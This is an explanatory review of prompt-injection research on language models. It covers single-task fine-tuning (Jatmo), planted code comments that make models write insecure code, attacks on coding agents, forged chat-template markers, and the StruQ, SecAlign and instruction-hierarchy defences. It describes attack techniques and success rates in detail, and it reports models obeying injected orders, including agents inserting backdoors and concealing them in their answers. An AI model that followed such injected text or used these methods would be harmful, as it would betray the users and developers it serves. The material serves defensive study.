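| Llama 2 7B, from base | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5 4B, from base | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, already tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

Training GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction-tuned model, on one narrow task gave it no protection against these attacks, as Piet and colleagues expected. This makes it more likely that using a base model itself adds some protection. The evidence would be stronger if Suri and McCrae had compared a matched pair, such as Llama 2 7B and its chat version. GPT-3.5-Turbo belongs to a different model family from the open models, and they trained it through OpenAI's service, whereas they trained the open models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

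The successes against the former base models are harder to reconcile with the first experiment. Averaged over all attacks, even the most resistant Galway model was hijacked about a thousand times as often as the Berkeley models. Too little training probably isn't the reason, because the Galway models were trained on more than three times as many examples. The Galway test used more varied attacks and a looser definition of success. A model that wrote a proper summary and added one word still counted as hijacked, whereas in the Berkeley test it had to abandon the task altogether. But when Piet and colleagues looked for partial successes in news summaries, they found only four, so the looser definition probably explains only part of the gap.

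Some of the Galway successes may also be false alarms. The test for the second attack looked for anything resembling a date, or for words such as "current date", which a summary could include even without the attack. A base model might also end its output with the attacker's word by copying the end of its input, without following the order in any useful sense. Suri and McCrae don't report a false-alarm rate on clean reviews, which would have shown how much this matters.

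### Whether better summarisers are easier to hijack

In the Galway table, attackers more often hijacked the models with higher ROUGE-L scores. Suri and McCrae conclude that there is a trade-off between quality and security, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following malicious ones.

Four models are too few to support this. The difference between the smallest Qwen model and Llama 2 is two successful attacks out of 144. GPT-3.5-Turbo is the only one of the four that was instruction-tuned, which could by itself explain its 100% attack success rate. Its ROUGE-L score is also inflated, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries and matches its own style. Only Qwen 4B is left as evidence for the trend. Model size doesn't explain its result, since Llama 2 is larger and attacks on it succeeded less often. A better test would take one base model, train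 it to several levels of summarising skill and attack each version.

A larger set of systems shows a weak trend in the other direction. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, attacked the entries in an annual translation competition and found that systems that translated clean text better also resisted attacks slightly better. A 10-point increase in translation quality on BLEU, a 100-point scale, was associated with a drop of about 1.6 percentage points in attack success, and quality accounted for only 14% of the variation between systems. Some kinds of models may have a trade-off, but it is clearly not a general rule.

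### Other single-task systems

The translation competition is also a broader test of single-task training. Miceli-Barone and Sun gave the systems questions to translate. In the simplest attack, they put an instruction before each question to answer it instead of translating it. They compared general-purpose models, prompted with four example translations, with language models trained specifically to translate.

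A GPT-4o mini judge classed 46% of the general models' outputs as answers, compared with 26% for the specialised models. The judge probably counted too many, because it also classed as answers 22% of the outputs from a group that includes conventional translation networks, which aren't trained to answer questions. The researchers also checked whether each output ended in a question mark, as a translated question should. The general models failed this check 38% of the time and the specialised models 5%. On both measures, specialised training reduced failures but did not eliminate them. Miceli-Barone and Sun do not separate the systems that started from base models from those that started from tuned ones, so their results support training on one task but provide little evidence about whether the starting model matters.

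Google Translate has shown the same weakness. In February 2026, users found that it sometimes answered a question in the text it was supposed to translate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, describes one question that triggered this about half the time, though several readers could not reproduce the behaviour. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* traced it to a new AI-powered mode and reported that the older mode was unaffected. The post's title uses "base model" to mean the underlying model, which the post describes as following instructions. It is unclear how Google adapted that model for translation, so the case isn't evidence for or against Jatmo.

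Research on defences has since moved towards general models. *RAISED* (October 2026) compares special prompts, a filter and two kinds of protective training, all on instruction-tuned models that can use software tools. It includes no single-task model. This is understandable, because an assistant that reads email and books travel has to accept new instructions all the time. Some of the Berkeley researchers also moved towards general models. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues instruction-tune a base model to follow instructions in the developer's prompt but not those in the data.

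Tuned models have also improved. *RAISED* describes the recent Qwen3.8-27B as having low attack success rates on two tests of tool-using assistants, even without an added defence. A developer who switched to a single-task model today would therefore probably gain less than the rates of 87% and 100% for GPT-3.5-Turbo suggest.

### Why a base model might still obey

Suri and McCrae attribute the injections that still succeed to the base model's pretraining data. Web text is full of tutorials, how-to articles and programming forums where an instruction is followed by its result. They argue that a base model learns this pattern, and that words such as "append", "ignore" and "rewrite" can trigger it even after the model is trained on a single task. They also saw injections succeed when they mixed languages or mentioned code. Words such as "python" could lead a model to ignore the reviews and write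 a program, which fits the idea that the attacker had changed what kind of document the input appeared to be.

The explanation is plausible, but Suri and McCrae inferred it from the outputs and did not test it. The models may also have seen actual instruction data during pretraining or midtraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) calls davinci-002, the base model behind Jatmo, a relatively "clean" example, but says that training on the outputs of other language models cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama. If the Llama and Qwen models had seen more instructions than davinci-002, that could be one reason the Galway models were easier to hijack.

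The single-task training itself could also be responsible. A Jatmo model trains on inputs that contain only data, which may teach it to treat any input as data to process. Hewitt and colleagues found that narrow training can instead make a base model answer general requests, even with little data. After training on 374 short programming exercises, Llama-2-7B won 16.9% of comparisons with an instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4%. Jatmo uses about as many examples (400), but the inputs in the programming exercises were themselves requests, such as one to write a particular function.

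Older experiments on base models with no single-task training are also evidence against the claim that only tuned models follow instructions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, a model had to repeat or capitalise sentences. The prompt gave several examples and told the model not to follow instructions in the sentences, and the last sentence contained a command. The smallest models could not do the task at all. In every series of models, performance improved with scale up to a point and then worsened. The report attributes the decline to larger models starting to follow the command. The series with the worst results at large scale had been tuned. The contest measured the probability each model assigned to the correct text, so the results do not show how often a model would have carried out the command.

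Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, found something similar when the injected instruction told models to answer a question instead of translating it. When translating from English into German or French, the largest versions of both GPT-3 and InstructGPT did much worse than medium-sized ones. Llama 2 base models also got worse with size if the prompt contained no example. With one example translation in the prompt, larger models mostly did better. Even one example seems to help show a base model what kind of document it is continuing, and Jatmo's training does the same with hundreds of examples.

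It seems that instruction tuning strengthens a tendency that base models already have in a weaker form. A researcher could test more directly where that tendency comes from by taking Bilibili's two small base models, one trained with instruction data and one without, training both to summarise reviews, and attacking them with the same injections. Code is a harder case for the Berkeley claim, because programmers often describe in comments what the next lines should do, and a base model learns from pretraining to write those lines.

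## Code assistants: planted comments in base and tuned models

If a base model receives an unfinished program that ends with the comment "delete the subscriber with this email address", it will most likely continue with code that deletes the subscriber. Unfinished code is therefore a natural way to test a base model, because the prompt needs no solved examples.

A comment of this kind also makes it hard to tell whether a model is continuing text or following an instruction, because both produce the same code. By contrast, a model that obeys an order injected into a product review writes something other than the expected summary. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2026 that planted comments led base and tuned models to write insecure code about equally often, but how to interpret this result depends on what their prompt asked for.

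### Insecure code without an attacker

In June 2021, GitHub released Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It used models from the Codex family, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code from GitHub. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion could introduce a known weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable for 24 of the 54 tasks in the main group. Rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which mistakes were likely.

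Copilot produced the most likely completion, which is not always the safest. Pearce and colleagues showed how much the surrounding code affects the safety of completions, using 17 versions of one task, a function that removes an email address from a database. In the original version, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When the file also contained another database function, none of 18 completions were vulnerable if that function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were if it was unsafe.

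Comments about security did not help. Adding "in a secure manner" to the description gave 10 vulnerable completions out of 25, and adding a note that an SQL injection weakness had been fixed gave 12. Each count comes from a single prompt, so these smaller differences may be due to chance, but the effect of the neighbouring function is too large for chance to explain. That effect suggests an attacker can influence a completion model without instructions, by placing insecure code where the model will continue from it.

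The review *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that later versions of Copilot did better but still wrote insecure code. It cites an analysis of Copilot's code in real GitHub projects, where 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets had security issues.

### How untrusted text reaches a code assistant

In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) consider an attacker who plants an instruction in text that a code assistant reads. As with the reviews in the Jatmo experiments, the model receives this text and the developer's text as one input, with no record of who wrote which part.

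Untrusted text reaches a code assistant when a developer pastes an answer from a forum, imports a library that contains example code, opens a file from a shared repository or uses the output of another tool. The attacker needs no access to the model, its training data or the developer's prompt. A popular package can reach more than 100,000 others that depend on it. Security tools can scan a pasted snippet for insecure code, but a planted comment may contain none, because the insecure code appears only when the model writes it.

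Coding agents, which can run commands and change files as well as suggest code, read even more text from strangers. On GitHub, they review proposed changes and sort bug reports, which anyone with an account can write. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that GitHub's website does not display HTML comments, although most agents receive them in the raw text. An agent can therefore read text in a bug report that the project's maintainer does not see on the website.

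### The Oxford experiment

Munir and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on 700 small web applications written with Flask, a Python framework. Each application had an unfinished function and a comment describing an insecure way to finish it, and together they covered ten classes of weakness. In one example, the function receives the name of a program from a visitor, and the comment describes code that runs that program on the server. For comparison, the models also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments.

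Every prompt described the model as a code completion assistant and contained instructions to complete the parts marked by the comment and return only the finished code. The tuned models received this text in their chat templates, while the base models received it under plain headings for the task, the input and the completed code. Each model generated one completion of up to 500 tokens per task, using greedy decoding.

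Five detectors scored the outputs:

- Bandit, a program that scans Python code for common security mistakes
- an analysis that traces user input to dangerous operations
- a set of handwritten patterns
- a search for exposed secrets, such as passwords
- Phi-3, a small language model acting as a judge

An output counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of medium or higher severity, even if the comment had requested a different weakness. The table gives the share of vulnerable outputs.

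| Model | Type | Ordinary tasks | Insecure comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 7B | Base | 3.6% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Base | 4.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| Granite 4.0 3B | Base | 4.4% | 92.3% |
| StarCoder2 3B | Tuned | 5.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Tuned | 3.0% | 85.0% |
| Granite Code 3B | Tuned | 3.7% | 86.7% |
| Granite 4.0 3B | Tuned | 1.7% | 84.1% |
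| CodeLlama 13B | Tuned | 2.9% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tuned | 3.6% | 84.7% |

Depending on the model, 86.2% to 91.0% of the vulnerable outputs had at least one weakness of high or critical severity. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

Munir and colleagues recalculated the rates without the handwritten patterns, which might have matched the same weaknesses that the comments requested. The rates were then about 62 to 79% for eight models and about 46 to 54% for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama. These are still far above the rates for ordinary tasks, but the main results depend on the choice of detector.

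### Comparing base and tuned models

With an insecure comment in the input, the base models averaged 86.5% vulnerable outputs and the tuned models 84.5%. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that two groups are alike, because with so few models it could easily miss a real difference. Munir and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the groups do differ by at least some chosen margin Δ. If δ is the true difference, the data have to rule out both of these possibilities:

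δ ≤ −Δ  and  δ ≥ +Δ

Testing each at the 5% level means checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The researchers set Δ at 10 percentage points. The measured difference was +2.0 points (interval −5.5 to +9.5), so the groups passed, though they would have failed with a margin of 5 points. A gap of 10 points is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with one of 7.

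The interval is wide because each model counts as one observation, and there are only ten. The two groups also contain different models. StarCoderBase, which has no tuned counterpart in the study, pulls the base average down. Without it, the base average would be 89.5%, five points above the tuned average.

The three matched pairs give a fairer comparison. The tuned version's rate was 2.7 points lower for DeepSeek-Coder, 3.7 points lower for Qwen2.5 and 8.1 points lower for Granite 4.0. The first two pairs passed the equivalence test. Granite did not, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 11.0 points. That whole interval lies above zero, which is evidence that tuning made this model somewhat less vulnerable.

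The base versions already showed the behaviour, so instruction tuning did not create it. It is unclear why the base versions' rates were slightly higher. The reason may be that base models often keep writing after they finish a task, which would have given the detectors more code to find a weakness in. The base versions in all three pairs also scored higher on ordinary tasks, which fits this explanation, but Munir and colleagues did not test it.

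### What the output screens missed

A developer could run a vulnerability detector on every completion and block those it flags. Munir and colleagues tried this with three of their detectors. Each detector had also helped decide which outputs counted as vulnerable, so they repeated the comparison with the tested detector excluded from that decision. The table gives the share of vulnerable outputs that each detector missed.

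| Screen | Missed, all five detectors as reference | Missed, screen left out of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Input tracing | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3 | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three | 21.6% | 25.5% |

The two conventional tools missed most of the vulnerable code. The result for all three screens together is less certain. In the first comparison, only the handwritten patterns or the search for secrets can have flagged the 21.6% that got through, and no person checked those labels, so some may be false alarms.

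### What the prompt authorised

In the attack Munir and colleagues describe, a developer makes a general request without knowing about the planted comment. In the experiment, however, the researchers prompted the model to complete the parts marked by that comment. A human programmer would also have read the comment as the specification, and a model that ignored it would have failed the task. The study therefore shows that base models follow instructions in their context when the request points to them. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not measure how often a separate injected instruction overrides the developer's request.

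In a smaller test, Munir and colleagues moved the comment to the top or bottom of the file in 30 tasks, and the share of vulnerable outputs stayed between 70% and 87%. This test has the same problem. The models had been told to look for the comment, and both were tuned.

The comparison with ordinary tasks also exaggerates the effect of the comment. All the attacked programs passed a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a security mistake. In Pearce and colleagues' study, about 40% of programs were vulnerable without an attacker because the tasks were risky. The tools and models differ too much for one figure to be subtracted from the other, but the vulnerable share of web applications with a neutral comment could be well above 5%.

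Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, provide the missing comparison by running the same tasks with and without an added comment. Their attacker controls the programmer's editor, for example through a malicious plug-in, and inserts one short comment above the line to be completed. A search program finds the comment by altering candidates and keeping those that produce the most insecure code. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a tuned model, the share of vulnerable completions rose from 22% to 73%. The increase was around 50 percentage points across the systems they tested, which included the completion model StarCoder-3B and GitHub Copilot. The code mostly still worked, so a programmer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

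This is stronger evidence that a comment can cause insecure code, but the comments are of a different kind. The search usually produced strings that people cannot easily interpret, and the attack needs much more access than posting a snippet on a forum requires.

The Oxford study also left out the large commercial models that most programmers use. It includes one example from a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When asked directly for code that lets users set their own administrative attributes, the model refused, but it wrote the code when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such models comply.

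### Why a base model acts on a comment

The Oxford result seems to contradict the idea behind Jatmo, that a base model trained for one task will treat injected instructions as data. Suri and McCrae attributed the exceptions they found to instructions in pretraining text. The explanation for code is similar but more direct. A base model acts on an instruction when carrying it out is the most likely continuation of the document.

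Training a model on a single task can change its most likely continuation of the same file. Piet and colleagues' Jatmo model for summarising code resisted every injection in their test, although its inputs were programs, because it had been trained to follow them with a summary. A base model trained only to complete code would probably not gain this protection, because its one task would be turning comments into code. Jatmo's defence depends on keeping instructions out of the data, which isn't possible in code completion because some of the data are instructions.

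The search by Jenko and colleagues supports this account. Some of their starting comments asked for a particular insecure element, but others gave no order. One kind stated that the program had already cleaned the user's input, which makes code without a safety check a natural continuation. For another kind, they had the model predict which comment would come before a vulnerable line. Comments developed on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a tuned model from another family, where they raised the share of vulnerable code from 22% to 55% and 59%, respectively.

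Jenko and colleagues also credit the models' ability to follow instructions, and their experiment does not separate the two causes. The Oxford experiment does not separate them either, because its headings for base models resemble the exercises in instruction data, which some of these models may have seen before tuning.

The Oxford result shows that base models, too, can act on instructions in their input. Tuning may still make a model more likely to carry out an order that does not fit the document around it. To test this, researchers could give both versions of a matched pair a file with a comment that orders the model to write something no programmer would write next, using a prompt that does not mention comments. If the base version obeyed as often as the tuned one, that would rule out this effect.

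### Attacks on current coding agents

Current coding agents use tuned models, so measurements of them cannot settle how tuned models compare with base models. These measurements do test separate instructions that the user never authorised, which the Oxford study did not. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. In the 15 coding scenarios, the attackers' text appeared in places such as comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. A typical goal was to make an agent insert a backdoor when the user had asked it to fix a bug. For an attack to succeed, the agent's final answer usually also had to show no sign of it.

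In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded. Across all scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those in the Oxford study, as expected when the order conflicts with the user's request. They include every failed experiment by every participant, and a determined attacker can try many times, so they don't measure that attacker's odds of success. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could also see the agent's conversation with the user, which gave them an advantage.

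Models are more likely to follow an injected instruction when it looks like part of the task. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents that read files and use tools, found that injected instructions compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. GPT-5 often treated these instructions as preparation for the task and carried them out along with the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so users would often have seen a normal result. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks through links to code repositories succeeded in all four attempts against each of four models, and in two of four attempts against the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6. With four attempts per model, this shows only that such attacks can work on recent models.

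Some attacks on coding agents work without a planted instruction. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid scripts that steal data in the test and configuration files of 20 real projects, then gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, ordinary programming tasks. The theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, and in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. The agent was doing what its user asked, so training it to ignore orders in comments would not have prevented the thefts. Adding security rules to the prompt produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run.

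Real attacks through hidden text still seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 and found 43 attacks on other people's agents. When they replayed these against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none. Removing HTML comments from the input stopped the attacks on that model. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed an insecure instruction in a visible comment or a source file.

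Removing hidden comments also removes the instructions that many projects use to direct their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems in issues, proposed changes and comments, and two thirds of them were instructions of this kind. But anyone who can comment on a project can write a message in the same format, and an agent cannot distinguish a maintainer's message from a stranger's by the words alone.

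## Chat templates and StruQ: telling a tuned model which text may instruct it

The application that runs a coding agent often has a record of where each piece of text came from, even when the source isn't clear from the text itself. A chat template lets the application pass some of that information to the model by giving each message a role, such as developer, user or tool. Training then teaches the model to treat the roles differently.

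OpenAI hoped in 2023 that such labels would eventually solve prompt injection. Tuned models have since become much harder to hijack, partly because developers now train them to ignore instructions in text that isn't supposed to instruct them. However, the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and a model follows them only as well as it has learned to.

### One message as a token sequence

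OpenAI's first widely known template was ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, which it used for the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, includes the tokens for a conversation in which the user has written only "Hello". The model receives seven numbers:

| Token number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100264 | Special token: a message starts here |
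| 882 | The word "user" |
| 198 | A line break |
| 9906 | The word "Hello" |
| 100265 | Special token: the message ends here |
| 100264 | Special token: a message starts here |
| 78191 | The word "assistant" |

The sequence stops just after the opening of the assistant's message, so the most likely continuation is a reply. When the reply is complete, the model generates token 100265 and the application stops generation. If the user writes again, the application sends the whole conversation with the new message at the end. A developer's standing instructions go at the beginning, in a message with the role "system".

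Only the two boundary tokens are special. The role names are ordinary words that work as roles because of where they stand. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, a study of how templates affect safety, write the general form as:

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here b and e are the tokens that begin and end a message, r₁ and r₂ are the user and model roles, m is the user's text, and ⊕ concatenates sequences.

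Newer templates have more roles. OpenAI's harmony format, used for its open-weight gpt-oss models, has five: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If the model looks up a web page, the application returns the page in a tool message, so the model can learn that such text comes from outside the conversation.

### A learned convention

The network computes each new token from all the tokens before it, whatever their roles. A web page in a tool message must be able to influence the reply, or the model could not summarise it. Training can make the model use the page's content without obeying its instructions, but nothing in the network enforces that distinction.

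A role label has little effect without training, as early ChatML shows. Its system role was meant for the developer's instructions, but OpenAI wrote in its documentation that it had so far trained its models on only a few system messages, and that examples in user messages influenced them much more. The documentation has since disappeared from OpenAI's code repository, but edwardzjl (2023) preserved a copy in *openai's chat markup language*.

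Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a user doesn't follow the template. They sent 520 harmful requests to eight chat models and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each response was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful responses for the four open models under four conditions. In the last condition, the attacker wrote the first few words of a compliant answer inside the assistant's message and let the model continue.

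| Model | Correct template | All markers removed | ChatML markers instead | Answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 84.2% |

These are jailbreaks, but they also show how much trained behaviour depends on the format. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to none of the requests with its own template and to half of them without any markers. Much of the caution it learned in training seems to depend on the text looking like a conversation. Without markers, 90.6% of Vicuna's responses contained no standard refusal, although only 40.4% were harmful. Many of the responses that were neither harmful nor standard refusals may have continued the text, as a base model would, but Jiang and colleagues don't describe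 them.

With ChatML's markers instead of its own, Vicuna gave almost as many harmful answers as with no markers. The two Llama models stayed about as cautious as with their own templates, and Mistral was more cautious than with its own. These three models seem to have treated another format as a conversation, which helps a developer who makes a small mistake in the template, but also an attacker who wants to forge a message.

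The models date from 2023 and 2024. The attacks need more control than a stranger who plants text in a web page would have. Someone running an open model can remove its markers, but the programming interfaces for Gemini and Claude did not let Jiang and colleagues do so. Training on examples of these attacks largely stopped them but made ordinary answers considerably worse.

### Forged markers

For prompt injection, the greater danger is that untrusted text contains a marker. Suppose a program pastes a product review into a template and then converts the whole string to tokens. If the review includes the text of the end and start markers, that text becomes real special tokens. The reviewer can then close the message that holds the review and open another in the system role. The model receives the same tokens as if the developer had written that message, so no training could teach it to tell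 the difference.

When OpenAI published ChatML, it warned in the documentation that the single-string version "inherently allows injections" from user input, and compared the problem to SQL injection. It also showed a safer representation, a list in which special tokens and ordinary text are separate entries. Microsoft's guide told developers to stop users from including the special tokens in their input.

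A program can prevent exact forgeries by converting marker strings in untrusted text into ordinary tokens instead of special ones. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays an explanation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gives an example from Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. With a popular library's default setting, the string that marks the assistant's turn became a single special token, number 32001; with another setting, it became six ordinary tokens. The model can distinguish the two, and only the first is a real marker. Willison noted that many programs failed to make this distinction.

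Even then, an attacker can write text that resembles a marker. Whether the model mistakes it for the start of a new message depends on its training, and the results with ChatML's markers suggest that ordinary chat training doesn't always prevent this mistake.

A base model has no chat roles, because instruction tuning introduces the templates that define them. Pretraining has not taught it that a system message outranks a web page. An attacker has no role to forge but can still imitate the layout of a few-shot prompt. If the prompt pairs reviews with summaries, for example, the attacker can end a review with the heading that introduces each summary. The developer cannot mark any of the input as having more authority than the rest, because a model has to be trained to respect such a mark.

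### StruQ: separating the prompt from the data

*StruQ* does this training to make the model more secure. Chen and colleagues start from a base model because they, like the designers of Jatmo, regard standard instruction tuning as a main cause of prompt injection. Unlike a Jatmo model, a StruQ model accepts any task, but it should accept tasks only from the developer.

The application passes the developer's prompt and the untrusted data separately to a conventional program, which Chen and colleagues call the front end, and this program joins them with delimiters. They started with the template of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. That template separates the parts with hash marks and words such as "instruction" and "input". Anyone can type those, so they replaced them with five new tokens reserved for the front end.

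A base model was not trained on the new tokens, and instruction tuning was too short to teach it their meaning from scratch. Each token's internal representation, or embedding, therefore starts as a copy of the embedding of the ordinary text it replaces. For example, the token for "instruction" starts with the embedding of that word, and the two embeddings then diverge during training.

Next, the front end deletes from the data any text that would turn into a reserved token. It also deletes double hash marks, because attackers could use them fairly successfully as a substitute. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, so the data cannot contain a real delimiter. One pass might not be enough because removing one string can create another: deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

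The last part is training, which Chen and colleagues call structured instruction tuning. They took a public set of examples, each with a prompt p, data d and a good response r, and left half of them unchanged. To a quarter, they added the prompt and data of another example:

(pⱼ, dⱼ, rⱼ) becomes (pⱼ, dⱼ + pᵢ + dᵢ, rⱼ)

The response stays the same. If pⱼ asks for a summary of some reviews and pᵢ asks for a translation, the data now contains the reviews followed by the translation request, but the correct output is still only the summary.

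In the remaining quarter, the added text imitates a finished exchange, with a fake delimiter, a fake answer to the developer's prompt, another fake delimiter, and then the new instruction. The fake answer has to differ from the correct one, or the model would learn to copy its input. Examples without data stay unchanged in both groups because they have no place for an injection.

No one has to write attacks by hand, because the added instructions are harmless requests from the same training set. The model should ignore them only because of where they appear in the input.

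### How StruQ performed

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B this way and compared them with versions that had ordinary instruction tuning. They attacked each model with 208 test examples that included data, injecting an instruction to print one fixed word at the end of the data. They then read the outputs containing that word to remove false alarms. The table gives the success rates for some of the attacks.

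| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| With an order to disregard earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| After a fake answer, exact delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| After a fake answer, near-copies of the delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Injections from the HackAPrompt competition | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
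| Written for each example by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Built for each example from the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

In the first four rows, an ordinary tuned model obeyed a stray instruction only 5 or 6% of the time, but 96% of the time when the preceding text made the first task look finished. The attacker succeeded mainly by changing what the document appeared to be, which is also how people steer base models. The models were lightly tuned and date from 2023, and a stronger assistant might follow a stray instruction on its own more often. Still, the tendency to continue a familiar pattern remains after tuning, and an attacker can use it together with the tendency to follow instructions.

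No attack that people had written in advance succeeded against StruQ more than 2% of the time. Attacks that use near-copies of the delimiters are the best test of the training, because the filter lets them through. The reserved tokens reliably mark where the real sections begin, and the model learned to ignore the imitations.

The last two attacks search for an injection that suits each example. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a second language model writes and revises the injections. Against the StruQ models, 68% of these injections were closely related in meaning to the developer's instruction, whereas StruQ's training used instructions picked at random. The other attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, requires full access to the model. It uses gradients, which measure how changing each token would affect the output, to build a string that usually makes no sense to a reader. This attack still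 worked more than half the time.

StruQ had little effect on the quality of the models' answers. GPT-4 judged those answers against an older OpenAI model's. Llama won 67.2% of the comparisons without StruQ and 67.6% with it, while Mistral's win rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) attributed StruQ's weakness to its training objective. For an input x that contains an injection, let y_w be the answer to the developer's instruction and y_l the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimises −log p(y_w | x), which makes y_w more likely but has no term for y_l. With a vocabulary of V tokens and an output of L tokens, there are V^L possible outputs, so raising the probability of y_w may do little to lower that of y_l.

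SecAlign instead uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss contains both answers:

loss(θ) = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

As before, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is its fixed earlier copy. The researchers set β to 0.1.

The preference pairs could be generated automatically, without people to judge the responses. If the developer's instruction asks for a Python function and the data ends with a question about dinosaurs, the function is the preferred response and the answer about dinosaurs is the rejected one. Both responses come from the original training set. About 90% of the injections were plain instructions, and the rest came after a fake answer.

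On Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the wrong answer to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the right answer less likely. The researchers then attacked five models with the same 208 examples and one-word instruction. The table shows the success rate of the most effective of three attacks that search for an injection automatically, for two models that their developers had already instruction-tuned.

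| Model | No added defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign reduced the success of the simpler, handwritten attacks to 0% on all five models. It did not noticeably reduce the quality of ordinary answers, whereas StruQ lowered Llama 3's score by about 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues recommend starting from an instruction-tuned model, because after training, those models resisted the search attacks better than those built from base models. They suspect that the developers' larger instruction datasets helped.

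The attackers in this test had full access to the defended model, so these are strong results. But the test counted an attack as a success only if the response began with the attacker's word. A model that first did its task and then carried out the injected instruction would have passed, and the Galway experiments with Jatmo models suggest that this happens. Researchers who later designed attacks specifically against these defences raised the success rates considerably, so the low rates show resistance only to particular attacks.

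### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign have two levels, the prompt and the data. OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several roles. Originally, a system message from the developer ranked above the user's message, which ranked above text returned by a tool. OpenAI trains the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. For the gpt-oss models, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

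The model relies on the application to assign these roles correctly. OpenAI (2024) stated in its published description of how its models should behave that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it. If a programmer pastes an incoming email into the user's message, the sender's words get the same priority as the user's. Microsoft's ChatML guide showed developers how to put reference data in the system message. That is safe for text the developer wrote, but a stranger's text placed there would get the highest priority.

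Public evidence on how well models follow the hierarchy is limited because OpenAI hasn't released its training method for others to apply. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, the first model OpenAI reported training with this method. They put the developer's instruction in the user's message and returned the data through a dummy tool. Injections that told the model to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 1% of the time.

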